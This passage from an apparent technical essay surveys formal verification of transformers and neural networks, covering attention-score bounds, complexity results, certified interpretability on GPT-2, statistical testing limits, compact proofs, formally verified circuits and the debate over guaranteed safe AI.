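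Some of the remaining looseness comes from treating the scores as independent, although they all depend on the same input. Even the bound on a single score can be loose, because the score multiplies two uncertain quantities. For example, if the query and the key both equal $x$, which lies between −1 and 1, the score $x^2$ is never negative, but a tool that bounds the query and the key separately has to allow for scores as low as −1.

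*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the product of query and key, rather than the softmax, makes the problem hard in the worst case. An efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case for one head if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens if the query varies as well. Once the scores can move by more than a constant amount, even a good approximation is hard to compute. The query normally does vary in a language model, because it comes from one of the input tokens.

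For small changes, Ataei gives bounds whose error shrinks with the square of the size of the change. On every attention head of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, these bounds were tighter than those of the standard method, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The standard method bounds each operation separately and adds up the worst cases, even if no single input could produce them all. Loose bounds can make a proof fail and a stable model look fragile.

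Ataei also shows that discrete inputs can help. If an engineer lists the permitted substitutes for each token, an efficient algorithm finds the exact worst case for a single head, even when the query varies. But in later layers each vector depends on many tokens, so a short list of substitutes for each token in the prompt becomes a very long list of possible vectors.

### What complexity theory rules out

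Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. Many verification questions have this form. If we could attach a checker to a generator so that the combined system accepted exactly those stores on which the generator fails, the generator would be consistent if and only if the combined system accepted nothing.

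When the text can have any length, no algorithm can tell for every transformer, even within a fairly simple class, whether any text exists that it accepts. The proof uses a puzzle about laying tiles with matching edges, which no algorithm can solve in general. The transformer accepts a text only if the text lists, row by row, the tiles of a valid solution. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a text exists would therefore solve the puzzle.

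Real models have a maximum input length and use a fixed number of bits for each number, and either restriction makes the question decidable. With a maximum length, one could in principle try every text. The problem is then NP-complete if we measure running time against the length limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if we measure it against the number of digits needed to write the limit. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions take at most exponential time to check.

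With fixed precision and no length limit, the problem is still NEXPTIME-hard. This is a stronger obstacle than NP-completeness because no algorithm can solve every instance of a NEXPTIME-hard problem in polynomial time, which has not been proved for NP-complete problems. Changing the architecture may not help, since *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) reports similar results for one of the main alternatives to transformers.

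These theorems rule out a tool that settles every question about every transformer. They allow tools that sometimes return no answer, and they don't show that any particular trained model is hard to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests matching types of transformers with simpler machines whose behaviour theorists already understand. If that worked for a generator, questions about it might become much easier to answer. Similarly, the teacher in the regular-expression experiments could compare two expressions completely because both were finite automata.

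### The largest transformers verified so far

Researchers have begun to apply verification to pretrained language models, though only small ones. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. They take a small box around the embeddings of one prompt and try to prove that an attention head gives the most weight to the same token everywhere in the box.

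Earlier research had grouped two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small because both look for repeated tokens. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove the property for each head on 60 sentences in which a name appears twice. At the smallest box size, they succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other.

The proofs for the first layer are fully mathematical. Those for deeper layers replace the earlier layers with a linear approximation, and Zhang and colleagues bound the approximation error by estimating it from samples and multiplying the estimate by a safety factor. They searched for violations in 450 cases and found none, which supports the results. But an estimate based on samples can miss the worst case, so the deeper-layer results are not proofs in the sense used for the collision-avoidance networks. Zhang and colleagues also have a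 strict bound, but it is much looser than the sampled estimate.

Certification succeeded in 41.1% of cases on GPT-2 medium, while a search for violations found none in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. Some of the gap must come from loose bounds, and some may come from violations the search missed.

The boxes are also tiny. Their sides correspond to 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn one token into its nearest neighbour, so each box contains just one real prompt. For a CEGIS loop, a proof over such a box is no better than running the model once on that prompt, because the next counterexample changes the text and moves the input far outside the box.

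Work on cryptographic proofs covers much larger models, but these proofs show only that a service ran a particular model on a particular input. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes such proofs, including one run with Llama 2 70B. A valid proof doesn't mean the model behaves well. In an early experiment with the smaller TinyLlama, the conversion to whole-number arithmetic was so coarse that the model wrote nonsense, and a proof could still have confirmed that the service did the computation correctly.

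### What testing can offer instead

Testing doesn't become harder in principle as a model grows, because the earlier limit on the failure rate, about $3/n$ after $n$ successful tests, holds for a model of any size or architecture. The method still gives a limit if a few tests fail, about $4.7/n$ with one failure and $6.3/n$ with two.

Low limits can be expensive. GPT-5.5 cost 2.4 cents per attempt in the AutoCedar experiments. At that price, 3,000 tests would cost $72 and give a limit of one in a thousand, while a limit of one in a million would need three million tests and cost $72,000. Each tenfold reduction in the limit costs ten times as much, whereas a proof, if one existed, would cover all rare failures at once.

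The limit applies only to the distribution $P$ from which the tests came, but we can sometimes extend it. Let $Q$ be the distribution of stores in actual use. If no store is more than $c$ times as probable under $Q$ as under $P$, then

$$\Pr_{Q}[\text{failure}]\;\le\; c\,\Pr_{P}[\text{failure}] .$$

If $c$ is 50, for example, a limit of one in a thousand becomes one in twenty. If $Q$ includes stores that could never occur in the tests, as can easily happen in a CEGIS loop, there is no such $c$ and the tests give no limit. Engineers also need new tests after they fix a failure, because if they keep adjusting a model until it passes the same 3,000 tests, its success on them is weak evidence of how it handles other stores.

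*BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a language model's output for a given prompt meets a constraint, instead of sampling outputs. A program can get such bounds by exploring the most probable beginnings of the answer and adding up the probabilities of the finished candidates. If candidates with a total probability of 0.3 fit the store, others with a total of 0.6 don't, and the remaining 0.1 is unexplored, the probability of a consistent candidate lies between 0.3 and 0.4.

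A lower bound on the probability that a sample fits the current store would be useful with a filter. If that probability is at least 30%, 13 samples are enough to bring the chance of finding none that fit below 1%. The bound holds without any assumption about a test distribution, but it applies only to that store, and computing it requires the model's token probabilities. It also can't reach 100% for ordinary sampling, since softmax leaves every wrong candidate some probability.

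### Using interpretability to shorten a proof

A proof that treats a model as a black box has to try every input. If researchers understand how the model works, they may be able to cover many inputs together. *Mechanistic interpretability* seeks this understanding by working backwards from the model's weights to the algorithm they carry out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such understanding makes proofs shorter.

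Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They examined the weights and found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one increases its attention by a factor of about 3.4. Even with one 50 and three 49s, the 50 therefore gets about 53% of the attention, and copying it gives 50 the highest score.

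The brute-force proof runs the model on all $64^4$ lists, about 16.8 million, and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. A shorter proof uses the fact that the output depends on a weighted average. Gross and colleagues show that the model is right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For example, the model is right on the list 12, 50, 30, 7 if it is right on the lists made from 50, 7 and 12 and on those made from 50, 7 and 30. There are at most $64^3$ such combinations, about 262,000. For lists of ten numbers, brute force would need about $10^{18}$ runs, while the number of combinations would stay the same.

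Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Since small numbers get little attention, a proof can assume the worst case for all of them together instead of checking each one. The table gives averages over the 151 models, with the amount of arithmetic rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
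| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The same, with a cheaper approximation of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

The averaging trick can tighten a bound by using a little knowledge of a model's structure. Suppose one part of a model contributes $-10y$ and another contributes $10y+z$, where $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1. The total is $z$, so its minimum is 0. If we bound the parts separately, their minimums are −10 and 0, which gives a bound of −10. We can instead subtract the second part's average over $z$, which is $10y+\tfrac12$, from the second part and add it to the first. The parts are then $\tfrac12$ and $z-\tfrac12$, and their minimums add up to the true minimum of 0.

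Gross and colleagues also found that more accurate explanations give better bounds for the same amount of computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a way to judge explanations, because a mistaken explanation of a model will generally lead to a weak bound.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small effects in the weights that nobody can explain. The attention scores in their models follow almost exactly one simple pattern, so approximating the combined table of scores by that pattern gives only a small error. But the table is a product of four matrices, and computing it in full takes time. Approximating each matrix separately avoids that computation. The proof must then allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way, and the resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, too loose to prove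 anything useful about accuracy.

A hundred errors of up to 0.01 each could add up to 1, but if their signs are random, the total is usually around 0.1. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the errors largely cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why they cancel. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for heuristic arguments about typical errors, which would not be strict guarantees.

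An accuracy bound is also weaker than consistency. A proof of at least 95.3% accuracy still allows failures on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million lists. The average model fails on about 13,000 of them, so even perfect interpretability could not prove that it always gives the right answer. For a candidate generator, a proof of this kind would bound the failure rate without sampling uncertainty, but still only for a stated distribution of stores.

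### Circuits with guarantees

Large models may contain small parts that account for particular behaviours. A *circuit* is a set of a network's components that researchers believe drives one behaviour. They usually test it by fixing all the other components at constant values and checking on sample inputs that the output hardly changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with a proof. If $f_G$ is the full network and $f_C$ the circuit, they require

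$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta\quad\text{for all } z\in\mathcal{Z},$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is a continuous region around some chosen inputs and $\delta$ is the permitted difference.

To check this, they place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to bound the difference. The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the requirement. The table compares this method with a search that uses samples. "Robust" is the percentage of circuits from the sample-based search that stay close to the full network throughout the region. The figure for the proof-based search is 100%.

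| Images | Time with samples | Time with proofs | Sampled circuits that are robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% |

The proved circuits were only slightly larger, so most sampled circuits failed for want of a few components.

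A search that removes components from a circuit one at a time can stop too early. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a circuit with three components, the last two of which cancel each other out. Removing either of those two alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a correct circuit with one component. They prove that the search avoids this problem if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions under which this is true. One condition is that the circuit stays accurate when the fixed values of the other components change.

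A circuit guaranteed to stay within $\delta$ of the full network throughout a region of inputs could shorten later proofs, because any property that the circuit satisfies with enough margin also holds for the network in that region. But proving the guarantee requires verifying the full network and the circuit together, which is at least as demanding as the proofs already out of reach for language models. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the progress of verification tools. Their experiments used image networks, and each guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of chosen inputs.

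### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argue for proofs of much broader requirements than consistency. Their approach combines a *world model*, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. They compare advanced AI with critical infrastructure, which has to meet high safety standards, and argue that developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe if it exceeds some level of risk or capability. They believe this could be feasible without making such systems uncompetitive.

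Andrew Dickson disputes the world model in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong claims about the real world. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes the same point about biology, where scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

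Defenders accept many of the practical difficulties but reply that circumstances are changing. AI systems are getting better at mathematics, which could make proofs much easier to produce, and more capable attackers would make ordinary testing less adequate. The talk *Provably Safe AI*, also published by FAR.AI, describes a way to avoid verifying a large network directly. In its example, an automated method studies a network that has learned to add, writes a Python program that does the same, and proves in the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly. The program can then replace the network. Similarly, Kobayashi and colleagues' tool read inequalities from a network's weights and then discarded the network. The speaker calls the addition example a toy, and nobody has extracted a program that could replace a language model as a candidate generator.

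Dickson's objection has much less force against the guarantee that a CEGIS loop needs. A stored counterexample is a definite input and a candidate program is a mathematical object, so running the program on the counterexample needs no model of the physical world. The objection does apply when the candidate is a certificate for a real machine, because the proof then depends on how well the equations describe the machine. The loop already has the structure that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, in which the verifier checks each candidate without a proof about the generator. For consistency with earlier counterexamples, the dispute is about whether proofs about networks can scale.

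Progress has so far been slow enough to support the sceptics. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that SMT solvers and related methods still work only for small networks, although it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. It also states that most defences for language models, including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantee. Developers of frontier models in 2026 accordingly published evaluation results and descriptions of the safeguards around the model instead of proofs. These can show that failures are rare under test conditions or that another component will catch them.

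The interval problem would make a good first test. A researcher could train a transformer on intervals within 0 to 31, for which about 606 billion stores fit some interval, and try to prove that it is consistent using far less computation than running it on every store. Success would show, for the first time, that a trained generator can have a short proof of consistency. To change the sceptics' minds about frontier models, the method would then have to work on a pretrained model with billions of parameters, for all prompts of a useful length, and produce a proof that an independent program can check.

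The defenders should become more doubtful if the accuracy researchers could prove kept falling towards zero as they added layers to a series of models, even though they understood each layer well and the models rarely failed in tests. That would suggest that the unexplained errors Gross and colleagues identified are a lasting barrier. A theorem that ordinary training usually produces networks without short proofs would be more decisive, since the existing hardness results concern only the worst case.
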